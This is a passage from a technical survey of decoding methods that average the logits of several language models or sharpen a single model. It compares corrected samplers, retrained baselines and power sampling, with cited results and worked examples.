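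| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

For Llama, ten particles took only 2.4 times as long as the uncorrected token-by-token ensemble, because the hardware can process them in parallel. The ensemble itself took almost six times as long as one model. Running the model under two prompts should only about double the time. The rest of the increase may come from the setup, in which two graphics cards ran the models and a third combined their predictions.

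Correction is much slower when the models have different tokenizers. Their tokens do not match, so the sampler works one byte at a time, which takes more steps and more computation per step. With ten particles, this took 76 to 155 seconds per document.

Kurennoy and colleagues timed Metropolis-Hastings on mathematics problems with two specialists on a single H200 GPU. At equal weights, the average response took 21.1 seconds without correction, 25.3 seconds with three candidates and 28.0 seconds with nine. Across the three weightings they tested, three candidates increased response time by 16% to 20%, and nine increased it by 29% to 35%.

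These percentages apply to a machine that handles one prompt at a time and has spare capacity. The number of generated tokens still grew almost in proportion to the number of candidates, from 273 to 2,442 with nine. On a busy server, that capacity would otherwise serve other users, so nine candidates could require much closer to nine times the original resources.

### Learned estimates of the continuation factor

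Generating better candidates requires information about $H$, the term that averaged logits leave out. Suppose we have some positive estimate $F(h)$ of $H(h)$, with $F=1$ for finished responses. We can include it in the next-token rule and adjust the normalizer to match:

$$q_F(v\mid h)=\frac{F(hv)\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i}}{\sum_u F(hu)\prod_i\pi_i(u\mid h)^{w_i}},\qquad z_F(h)=\frac{\sum_u F(hu)\prod_i\pi_i(u\mid h)^{w_i}}{F(h)}.$$

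When we multiply these along a response, each $F$ in a numerator cancels the same $F$ in the next denominator, leaving the original weighted product divided by $F$ at the prompt, which is a constant. So $p$ is proportional to $q_F$ times the product of the new normalizers. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the dominance theorem and the lower bound on improvement still hold with $q_F$ in place of $q$. If $F$ equals $H$ everywhere, the recursion for $H$ makes every $z_F$ equal one, so a single draw from $q_F$ is an exact sample from $p$.

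An imperfect estimate therefore makes the sampler less efficient but does not change its target. In the two-token example, the correct value after b is 0.6. An estimate of 0.7 raises the probability of a from 50% to 59%, most of the way to the correct 62.5%. An estimate of 1.5 lowers it to 40%, so the correction starts from a worse distribution than the averaged logits provide. The corrected sampler is then guaranteed only to improve on $q_F$, and with few candidates it may still be worse than plain $q$.

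Zhao and colleagues use estimates of this kind, called twist functions, inside sequential Monte Carlo. The twists let the sampler weight a particle by how it is likely to continue as well as by the tokens it already contains. To learn them, Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning, which adapts methods for training energy-based models. Training raises the twist on prefixes of samples from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current sampler produces, until the two sets are hard to tell apart. This is circular, because the twist is supposed to provide the samples from the target. In practice, training has to start from approximate samples, and if these miss an important region, the twist will not learn to guide the sampler there.

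For products of models, responses sampled from $q$ are also a more direct source of training data. $H(h)$ is the average, under $q$, of the product of the later step normalizers, so each response gives one noisy label for every prefix it contains. A network fit to these labels with squared error would converge to $H$ given enough data.

The noise may be a serious obstacle. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained value models for a single reward and compared two ways of using such labels. Fitting the value of every prefix to the final reward of the one observed response produced nearly uniform values, especially later in the response. Fitting only the average value over all prefixes to that reward gave more varied predictions and better-scoring responses. The second method does not ensure that the value of any particular prefix is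 right. That would be a weakness in a decoder without correction, but it is tolerable if importance weights are applied afterwards. They also found that applying the value model only at the 20% to 80% of tokens where the base model was most uncertain gave the best balance of quality and computation. Applying $H$ only at uncertain tokens could work too, since the continuation factor has little influence on a token that is already almost certain.

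Another drawback of a learned $H$ is that it depends on the mixture weights, so a network trained for an equal mixture of two specialists would be wrong for an 80 to 20 mixture. Either the network takes the weights as an input, as in the robotics work of Hunt and colleagues, or each new setting requires more training.

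## Comparisons with retrained models

Averaging logits is meant to replace retraining, so researchers can test it by retraining some of the models and comparing the results. Several studies have found that the two methods perform about equally well, which is the main evidence that the bias of the token-level product is tolerable in practice. This evidence is indirect because the studies mostly compare rewards and win rates, not distributions over responses.

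### Retraining at other penalty strengths

The first comparisons date from 2024 and used models that are small or old by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which combines the logits of a reference model and one aligned model to approximate a model trained at penalty strength $\beta/\lambda$. They compared each approximation with a model they had trained at that strength.

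"Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models" describes a toy problem in which T5-small was trained to summarize news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and $-1$ for all others. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards across the values of $\lambda$, and their summaries had similar length distributions. The similar rewards are weak evidence that DeRa approximates retraining well, because any reasonable approximation would earn nearly the full reward from $\lambda=1$ upward. The aligned model used $\beta=0.1$, and at that strength an exact optimum would divide the odds of a summary outside the range by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even if only 1% of the reference model's summaries had the right length, more than 99% of the optimum's would. The similar length distributions are better evidence, though a decoder could get the lengths right and still choose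 the wrong content.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Liu and colleagues aligned T5-Large on summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human preferences and $\beta=0.1$. They varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 judged which of two summaries was better for each of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for $\lambda$ above one, where DeRa extrapolates beyond the aligned model. DeRa also correctly predicted that a weaker penalty would improve on the original setting. With 1,000 comparisons, however, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test could not detect small differences.

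DeRa did less well on a second metric, which measures how often a model gives the summary people preferred a higher average log probability per token than the one they rejected. DeRa matched the retrained models for small $\lambda$, but the gap grew as $\lambda$ increased, which Liu and colleagues expected for extrapolation. This metric uses the probabilities of fixed texts, so it can reveal differences that a judge of sampled summaries would miss. The gap could come from normalizing at every step, from imperfect training, or from both. Scoring the same texts with $\log q(y)+\log\rho(y)-\log Z$, with $Z$ estimated from samples, would show how much of the gap comes from the normalization.

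Liu and colleagues also used DeRa to choose a penalty strength for Zephyr-7b, a chat model. A sweep over $\lambda$ suggested that doubling the penalty would barely affect the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following. They retrained the model at that strength, and it scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. When the resources needed for decoding matter, they recommend using the averaged logits to find promising strengths, then retraining only at those.

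### Retraining on combined rewards

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding (MOD) with multi-objective RLHF, which trains a new model on the weighted sum of the rewards. Starting from Llama-2-7B, they used PPO to train one specialist model per reward. For Reddit summaries, the rewards measured quality and faithfulness to the post. Across eleven weightings, MOD generally achieved better combinations of the two rewards than the retrained models.

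The results for a chat assistant were less consistent. MOD performed worse than the retrained models when balancing harmlessness with humor. In a separate test with models specialized for better and safer answers, it performed slightly worse than MODPO, which retrains on a combined objective using direct preference optimization (DPO).

MOD can score higher than the model it approximates, possibly because the plots show only rewards, while the theory is about rewards minus a KL penalty. A decoder can earn more reward than the optimum by moving further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards are not a complete argument for a method, but they could not measure the penalty in the usual way because MOD decodes greedily. (A greedy decoder's KL divergence from the reference is $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is large for almost any long response, so comparing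 it with a sampled policy's divergence would not be very informative.) They instead provide example responses to show that MOD stays reasonably close to the reference.

### Retrained models fall short of the optimum

The other possible reason is that the retrained model is not optimal either. Let $\pi_R$ be the retrained model and $\pi^*$ the exact optimum for the combined reward. The identity for the alignment objective $J$ gives

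$$J(\pi_R)-J(q)=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

If the two tie, they are equally far from the optimum, but both could be far from it and from each other. With exact specialists, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is the error from normalizing at every step, but with real specialists it also includes their own errors.

A later study suggests that training can fall well short. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, used DeRa with $\lambda=2$ as a baseline for a method of their own. In a separate test of training settings, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at half the original $\beta$, which is exactly the strength that $\lambda=2$ imitates. They do not compare these two results directly, but the scores come from the same benchmarks:

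| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 25.2 | 45.5 |
| DeRa from that model, $\lambda=2$ | 36.5 | 58.0 |
| DPO retrained, $\beta=0.005$ | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| DPO retrained, $\beta=0.005$, ten times the learning rate | 6.1 | 9.7 |

On Arena-Hard, DeRa gained 12.5 points over the original model, while retraining gained 1.2. DeRa had tracked the retrained model in 2024, but here it went much further in the same direction. A likely explanation is that the training run stopped early. Halving $\beta$ doubles the exact optimum's log ratios to the reference, up to a constant. DeRa directly doubles the difference between the aligned model's logits and the reference's, whereas a training run of limited length may not get that far. The bias of the token-level product is an unlikely cause, since for $\lambda$ above one the product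 gives too little probability to the responses on which the aligned model and the reference differ most. The last row of the table also shows that the learning rate affected the retrained model far more than $\beta$ did.

Extrapolation was less reliable for smaller models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, DeRa with $\lambda=2$ lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 15.6% to 9.9%. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised that rate from 11.6% to 19.8% but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval rate from 11.4% to 4.5%. (The paper lists identical AlpacaEval results for DeRa on these two models, so one pair may be a copying error.)

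Research on models that adapt to a stated preference supports the same conclusion. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a single Llama-2-7B model to follow weights given in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". On assistant tasks, it matched or exceeded multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate model for each weighting and which they call an oracle. Training the single model took 9 GPU hours, against 102 for eleven separate models. MOD would need two specialists, which would take about 19 hours to train, judging by the training time of a method that averages the specialists' parameters. The study's quality measures leave out the KL penalty, so some of the single model's advantage may come from moving further from the reference. Still, matching a retrained model is clearly a less demanding standard than matching the best achievable policy.

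He, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *One Model for All* that one adaptable model outperformed their retrained baselines. They also trained agents on weighted sums of two rewards in a small game where an agent can fish or gather wood, and one reward dominated the results whatever the weights. This may be due more to the objective than to the training. If nothing penalizes extreme behaviour, the best policy for a weighted sum can be to pursue only one of the rewards.

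### Averaging heads on a shared model

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) made the most recent direct comparison between averaged logits and a model trained on a combined objective. They gave one language model several output heads, each of which computes logits for one objective from the model's internal state. They jointly trained the heads and the shared model with DPO, then averaged the heads' logits with equal weights. The tasks were mathematics, Python tutoring, and general questions. The scores below are averages over three runs.

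| Task and measure | MODPO | Best single head | Averaged heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics: engagement | 0.737 | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.689 |
| Tutoring: engagement | 0.360 | 0.448 | 0.451 |
| General questions: helpfulness | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| General questions: honesty | 0.348 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| General questions: truthfulness | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.248 |

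The averaged heads did better than MODPO on five of the seven measures and slightly worse on the two accuracy measures. But most of the improvement in engagement was present before averaging. In mathematics, even the head trained for accuracy scored 0.867 on engagement, far above MODPO. On general questions, averaging helped, since the average beat each individual head on all three measures.

The averaged heads had a smaller advantage over MODPO on questions where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty conflict. Helpfulness was almost the same, at 0.612 for the averaged heads and 0.613 for MODPO, while honesty was 0.353 and 0.339, respectively. These questions are a harder test because the token-level product goes wrong when some choices lead to more conflict than others.

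These results are only partly relevant to separately aligned models. The heads are linear functions of the same internal state, so averaging their logits is the same as using one head with averaged parameters. Each head also depends on a shared model that the other objectives helped to train, so no head is optimal for its own objective alone. The theory therefore does not show that the sequence-level mixture of the heads is the best policy for the combined reward. The heads also started as nearly identical copies, which may keep their disagreement small. If so, the theory predicts only a small difference between the token-level product and the sequence-level mixture.

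### Equal rewards from different distributions

Suppose we had a perfectly retrained model. Similar average rewards would still not show that the token-level product is close to it.

We can see this by changing the rewards in the earlier branching example. Set $\beta=1$ and let the reference model choose the first token, a or b, with equal probability. After a, both rewards are zero. After b, the response has ten more tokens, with two equally likely options for each. One option adds $\ln3$ to the first reward and subtracts it from the second, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined reward is zero for every response, so the best policy is the reference, which starts with b half the time.

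Each specialist, however, can obtain its own reward after b, so both specialists and their token-level product start with b 99.4% of the time. After b, the specialists' preferences cancel, so the product picks each of the two options with equal probability. Both rewards therefore average zero under the product, as they do under the optimum. A plot of the two rewards would show the two policies as a single point, although the product almost always starts with b and the optimum does so half the time. The product's entire loss of 0.66 nats comes from the KL penalty, which such plots leave out.

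Reward can get worse as the samples get closer to $p$. Kurennoy and colleagues combined a helpfulness specialist with a harmlessness specialist, both trained from a small Gemma model, and corrected the samples with Metropolis-Hastings. With 17 candidates, the correction reduced the average KL divergence from $p$ by at least 0.06 to 0.28 nats, depending on the weights. The weighted reward did not clearly change at one of the three weightings and fell at the other two, where ranking the decoders by reward would have favoured the more biased one. The reward models rated the corrected responses as more harmless but less helpful. The specialists were imperfect, but reward can fall in this way even with exact ones.

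Greedy decoding makes comparisons even harder to interpret, since it samples from neither distribution. In the earlier two-token example, where the disagreement branch has a 55% probability, greedy decoding of $q$ and $p$ always produces different first tokens, which exaggerates the bias. Greedy decoding can also conceal the bias. If both models give that branch 45% instead, the sequence-level mixture gives it 33%, but greedy decoding takes the other branch under either distribution.

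A study could isolate the bias by comparing samples from $q$ with corrected samples from $p$, using the same specialists, and reporting the KL penalty along with the rewards. Adding a retrained model would show how large the bias is relative to ordinary training error.

### Training through the averaged logits

The mismatch between $q$ and $p$ does not arise if developers average the logits during training as well. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging in the post training*, combine a frozen reference model with a trainable one:

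$$b_{\mathrm{mix}}(v,h)=(1-\alpha)\,b_\theta(v,h)+\alpha\,b_{\mathrm{ref}}(v,h).$$

The reference is a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, which makes it good at presenting answers in the required format. The trainable model starts from the original instruction-following model. At each step, the method samples eight answers per question from the softmax of the mixed logits. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and properly formatted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. It updates only the trainable model's parameters $\theta$ and uses no KL penalty.

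Training samples answers from the token-level product and uses their rewards to improve it. The token-level product does not have to approximate a product over complete responses. If a first token tends to lead to problems later in the answer, answers that start with it get lower rewards, and training lowers its probability. The trainable model can therefore learn about later consequences that a fixed average of logits would not account for.

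Averaging does not limit what the mixed policy can learn either, at least in principle. To produce any next-token distribution $\pi$ with positive probabilities, the trainable model needs the logits

$$b_\theta(v,h)=\frac{\log\pi(v\mid h)-\alpha\,b_{\mathrm{ref}}(v,h)}{1-\alpha}.$$

With equal weights, the trainable model's logits are $2\log\pi-b_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so it has to compensate for the reference wherever the two should differ, and it may work poorly alone. On Chinese school mathematics problems, the smallest trained model used the right format only 28.5% of the time without its reference, while the reference alone did so 81.5% of the time. The two models must therefore run together after training, which takes roughly twice as much compute as decoding with one.

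Gan and Zhu tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with GRPO that starts from the fine-tuned reference and uses a KL penalty. On 500 held-out problems per task, the mixed policy was more accurate than GRPO, or about as accurate, in all nine combinations of task and model size. It also outperformed GRPO without a penalty in a test on competition mathematics. Adjusting $\alpha$ during training made little difference compared with keeping it at 0.5. The scores come from greedy decoding, which is less of a problem here than in the earlier comparisons because the claim is about accuracy, not closeness to $p$.

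Part of the mixed policy's advantage may come from a better starting point. Before any reinforcement learning, an equal mixture of the 1.5-billion-parameter models' logits solved 55.6% of the school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned reference solved 39.8%, and the original model scored zero because it never used the required format. Averaging probabilities instead of logits reached at most 50.6%. Starting ordinary GRPO from a single model trained to imitate the mixture would show how much of the benefit comes from continuing to average during training.

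Training a model to imitate averaged logits does not by itself remove the mismatch, because the imitation target is $q$ and a perfect imitator would reproduce its bias. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to imitate DeRa's combined logits, which gives a single model that takes less compute to run. They combined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and concise. With $\lambda=1.5$, the resulting model used 37% fewer tokens than the original, compared with 34% for the reinforced version, and was at least as accurate as both on three mathematics benchmarks. Gan and Zhu's method avoids reproducing the bias of $q$ because it trains on the rewards of the complete answers that the averaged logits produce.

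## Evidence from sharpening a single model

The gap between normalizing at every step and normalizing once also exists for a single model, where researchers have measured it more thoroughly. A developer can favor responses to which a model already assigns high probability by raising its probabilities to a power $\alpha>1$. Doing this at every step is the same as sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, while doing it once over whole responses gives the power distribution.

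### The missing factor for one model

Let $q$ now stand for low-temperature sampling from a model $\pi$, and $p$ for its power distribution. The identity $p(y)=q(y)\rho(y)/Z$ still holds, with

$$z(h)=\sum_v\pi(v\mid h)^\alpha,\qquad H(h)=\sum_{\text{rest}}\pi(\text{rest}\mid h)^\alpha.$$

Even with a single model, $z$ falls below one wherever the next token is uncertain. It equals one if a single token has all the probability and $N^{1-\alpha}$ if $N$ tokens are equally likely, so two equally likely tokens give $z=1/8$ at $\alpha=4$. The continuation factor $H$ therefore measures how concentrated the model's completions are, whereas for several models with weights that sum to one it measures how well the models agree.

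Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, state this in terms of Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals $\log N$ for $N$ equally likely outcomes. If $S_\alpha(hv)$ is the Rényi entropy of the completions that follow token $v$, then $H(hv)=e^{-(\alpha-1)S_\alpha(hv)}$ and

$$\frac{p(u\mid h)}{p(v\mid h)}=\frac{q(u\mid h)}{q(v\mid h)}\;e^{-(\alpha-1)\left(S_\alpha(hu)-S_\alpha(hv)\right)}.$$

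Compared with low-temperature sampling, the power distribution favors tokens that lead to a few probable completions over tokens that lead to many improbable ones.

A two-token example from Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, shows how large the difference can be. The model starts with a with probability $1/(1+R)$ and otherwise with b. Only one ending can follow a, while $N$ equally likely endings can follow b. The probabilities of starting with a are

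$$q(\text{a})=\frac{1}{1+R^\alpha},\qquad p(\text{a})=\frac{1}{1+R^\alpha/N^{\alpha-1}}.$$

For $R=3$, $N=10$ and $\alpha=4$, the model starts a response with $a$ with probability 0.25. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of starting with $b$, so only 1.2% of responses start with $a$. The power distribution starts with $a$ 92.5% of the time, because the single response that starts with $a$ has probability 0.25 under the model, while each response that starts with $b$ has probability only 0.075. With large enough $R$ and $N$, the low-temperature and power distributions barely overlap.

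The same example shows why no rule that uses only the next-token probabilities can close the gap. If only one ending could follow b, the first-token probabilities would be the same, but the power distribution would start with the token a 1.2% of the time instead of 92.5%. Any such rule must therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Tomihari and Sato reach a similar conclusion for sequential sampling. They weight each partial response by its true probability under $p$ and show that only the next-token rule of $p$ itself keeps these weights as even as possible. Computing that rule requires a sum over all completions.

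That result doesn't rule out learning the rule in advance. Tomihari and Sato trained models to imitate samples from a power sampler, and these models could match or exceed the sampler's performance with much less computation per response.

They also show that the power distribution $p$ is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/(\alpha-1)$ when the reward for a response is its own log probability $\log\pi(y)$. As $\alpha$ increases, the expected accuracy under $p$ changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and $\log\pi(y)$ under $p$. Accuracy therefore rises if more probable responses are more often correct, and falls if they are more often wrong.

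### Accuracy gains from power sampling

The covariance is plausibly positive in reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that must compute 2 + 2. With probability 0.4 the model plans first, and then answers correctly 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 55% of the time. At $\alpha=4$, the model plans 16.5% of the time under low-temperature sampling and 55% of the time under the power distribution. Accuracy is 71% for the original model, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution. The example assumes that the better strategy has the more predictable ending. If guessing led to one wrong answer with near certainty, the power distribution would favor guessing.

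*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested the idea on real models. Its sampler builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten Metropolis-Hastings updates after each new block. Each update regenerates the text from a random position onward at low temperature, then accepts or rejects the result. On competition mathematics, the sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared the sampler with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single response on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming tasks), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

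| Model and test | Original model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
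| Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini: HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini: GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and beat it on programming for all three models. But low-temperature sampling produced most of the gain over the original model. Averaged over the nine rows, it raised accuracy by 14.1 percentage points, and power sampling added another 6.6.

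Ji and colleagues replaced the Metropolis-Hastings updates with a direct estimate of the missing factor $H(hv)$, which is an average over the model's own continuations,

$$H(hv)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid hv)}\big[\pi(\text{rest}\mid hv)^{\alpha-1}\big],$$

so a decoder can estimate it by generating some. Their sampler considers eight candidates at a time and generates eight continuations for each. Normalizing noisy estimates introduces a bias, which they reduce with a jackknife, a standard technique that recomputes the result with each continuation left out in turn. Without the jackknife, accuracy fell by 4.3% on average.

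The method was up to about ten times faster than Karan and Du's sampler and at least as accurate in every comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.8% of MATH500, 75.6% of HumanEval and 34.9% of GPQA. But simpler methods sometimes did better. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling scored 43.0% on GPQA, while the new method scored 36.4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote over 16 answers solved 78.9% of MATH500, while the new method solved 75.8%.

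Zhou and colleagues reran the main samplers on five models and averaged the scores over repeated runs. They also introduced a variant of Karan and Du's sampler that regenerates from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. These positions tend to be decision points. When they regenerated responses to MATH500 problems from the positions with the largest jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from the positions with the smallest jumps. The scores below are averages over the five models, in percent. AIME26 is a mathematics competition with harder problems than MATH500.

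| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
| Low temperature | 63.9 | 64.3 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 67.6 | 67.0 | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 69.2 | 65.7 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Ji and colleagues' estimator | 68.7 | 64.9 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Regenerating at decision points | 69.9 | 68.4 | 34.1 | 8.9 |

In this replication, Karan and Du's sampler scored about 4 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH500 and 3 points higher on HumanEval, but no higher on GPQA. The advantage of Ji and colleagues' method on HumanEval almost disappeared, although Zhou and colleagues had to write their own implementation. The gains on mathematics are real, but low temperature accounts for most of the improvement on every test except AIME26.

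### Whether the samplers reach their target

If these samplers drew accurately from the power distribution, they would have the same accuracy at the same $\alpha$. Ji and colleagues report 75.6% for their method and 62.2% for Karan and Du's on HumanEval, with the same model and the same $\alpha$. This gap is hard to attribute to chance, so at least one of the two samplers must have drawn from a distribution noticeably different from the power distribution.

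*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* points out that Karan and Du's implementation would not converge to the power distribution even with unlimited updates. Each update regenerates text only up to the response's current length, so a response can get shorter but never longer, and the acceptance rule doesn't account for this. Suppose a model ends or continues with equal probability at each step, up to two tokens. With $\alpha=2$, the power distribution ends immediately two thirds of the time. The sampler eventually gets stuck on one-token responses, half of them unfinished, and its total variation distance from the power distribution settles at one half. Allowing every update to regenerate up to the maximum length removes the error.

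Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined three kinds of sampler and concluded that none gets close to the power distribution on a realistic budget:

- In Metropolis-Hastings, the log probabilities of competing blocks differ by tens of nats. At high $\alpha$ the sampler almost never accepts a less probable response, so it climbs toward a nearby peak and stays there.
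- In Ji and colleagues' method, the terms of the average are probabilities of long continuations raised to the power $\alpha-1$, which can differ by hundreds of nats. The largest term dominates, so the estimate depends on the single best continuation.
- In sequential Monte Carlo with 64 particles, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. The final particles shared only six distinct beginnings, and their probabilities barely changed when $\alpha$ rose from 1.5 to 4.

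All three search for probable responses. To test whether such a search is enough, Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel, kept the four most probable partial responses every 64 tokens, and copied them to bring the set back to 16. This procedure isn't designed to sample from the power distribution.

They also trained a model to match the power distribution directly. Training started from low-temperature sampling, so the added parameters only had to learn the term that low-temperature sampling omits, $\frac1\alpha\log H(hv)$, for each candidate token. The table gives their results on MATH500 at $\alpha=4$, in percent.

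| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Keeping the most probable partial responses | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Model trained toward the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

On mathematics, the simple search gained nearly as much as sequential Monte Carlo. On GPQA it did worse than low temperature for all three models, but sequential Monte Carlo's largest gain there was less than one point. The trained model did best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring 41.0% on GPQA against 35.1% for low temperature. For Phi-3.5-mini, it beat low temperature by two points on MATH500 and matched it on GPQA.

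With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed toward very short responses. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the power distribution itself, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a model ends its response immediately once in a million times, and otherwise writes one of $e^{50}$ equally likely solutions, which requires only 0.1 nats of uncertainty per token over 500 tokens. Raising these probabilities to the power $\alpha=4$ gives the empty response a weight of $10^{-24}$ and all the solutions together a weight of $e^{-150}$, or about $10^{-65}$, so the power distribution would almost always return an empty response. An instruction-tuned model can avoid this if its training has made such early endings improbable enough. Karan and Du's responses on MATH500 were longer than the original model's, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600, which is another sign that their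 sampler was far from its target.

### What the accuracy gains can be attributed to

Accuracy is an average of zeros and ones, so a sampler's accuracy can differ from the power distribution's by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance were small, the sampler's accuracy would be a good estimate of the power distribution's. No one has shown that it is small for the practical samplers, so their scores are very weak evidence of how accurate the power distribution is.

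The gains over low temperature are better described as the result of using more computation to find probable responses. Zhou and colleagues' results also fit this description. Their variant produced more probable responses than Karan and Du's sampler and was more accurate, but better convergence and better search would each have both effects. They also compared it with best-of-N sampling, which generates complete responses and returns the one with the highest average log probability per token. With roughly equal numbers of generated tokens, their method did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, so choosing among complete responses is not always enough to match it. However, they did not test the search that prunes partial responses, which was the closest rival in the other study.

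The trained model is the most direct test of the power distribution, but it too is limited, because its training loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,p)-\log Z$ and $Z$ is unknown. The loss can show which of two models is closer to the power distribution, but not how close either is. The mixed results therefore make it doubtful that the power distribution is a reliably better target than low temperature, but they don't prove that it isn't.

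### Distortion at a fixed length

*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) measures the gap between $q$ and $p$ more directly, without testing whether either gives better answers. It covers low-temperature sampling, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. For top-k and nucleus sampling, $z(h)$ is the total probability of the kept tokens, and $p$ is the model's distribution restricted to responses that use only kept tokens.

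Local normalization distortion is defined as the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$, which equals $Z/\rho(y)$. The unknown $Z$ cancels when two responses are compared. The experiment used Llama 2-7B to generate 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts for each setting and measured how much the distortion differed within each pair. The settings were chosen so that the three methods had similar step normalizers on average, to make the comparison fair.

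The table gives the median difference in log distortion. The last column is a rough conversion to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which uses the variance formula from the section on exactness and assumes $\log\rho$ is normally distributed.

| Setting | Median difference (nats) | Implied KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=5$ | 9.82 | 53 |
| Temperature 0.86 | 5.97 | 20 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.65 | 4.58 | 12 |
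| Top-k, $k=50$ | 3.26 | 5.8 |
| Temperature 0.95 | 2.29 | 2.9 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Top-k, $k=150$ | 1.89 | 2.0 |
| Temperature 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.86, which raises its probability to a power of only 1.16 before normalizing, changes the relative probability of two texts by a factor of at least 392 in half of all pairs. Nucleus sampling distorts relative probabilities the least because it keeps a similar share of the probability at every step, so its normalizers vary little.

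These figures help explain why power sampling is difficult. At a divergence of 20 nats, reweighting complete low-temperature samples would take hundreds of millions of candidates, by Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold. Karan and Du and others used a temperature of 0.25 in their experiments, which is much further from the original model. However, their models were solving mathematics problems and may have been more certain about each token than Llama 2 was when continuing the single word "The". That would reduce the distortion.

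### The dispute over global normalization

Kempton and Burrell regard the distortion as a defect. They measure quality by the average log probability of the text under the model, without collecting human judgments, and diversity by the entropy of the decoder's distribution. By this standard, normalizing once over the whole sequence is better almost by definition, because the power distribution has the highest average log probability of any distribution with the same entropy. In experiments with 15-token texts, top-k and nucleus sampling also produced more probable text at a given entropy when normalized over whole responses.

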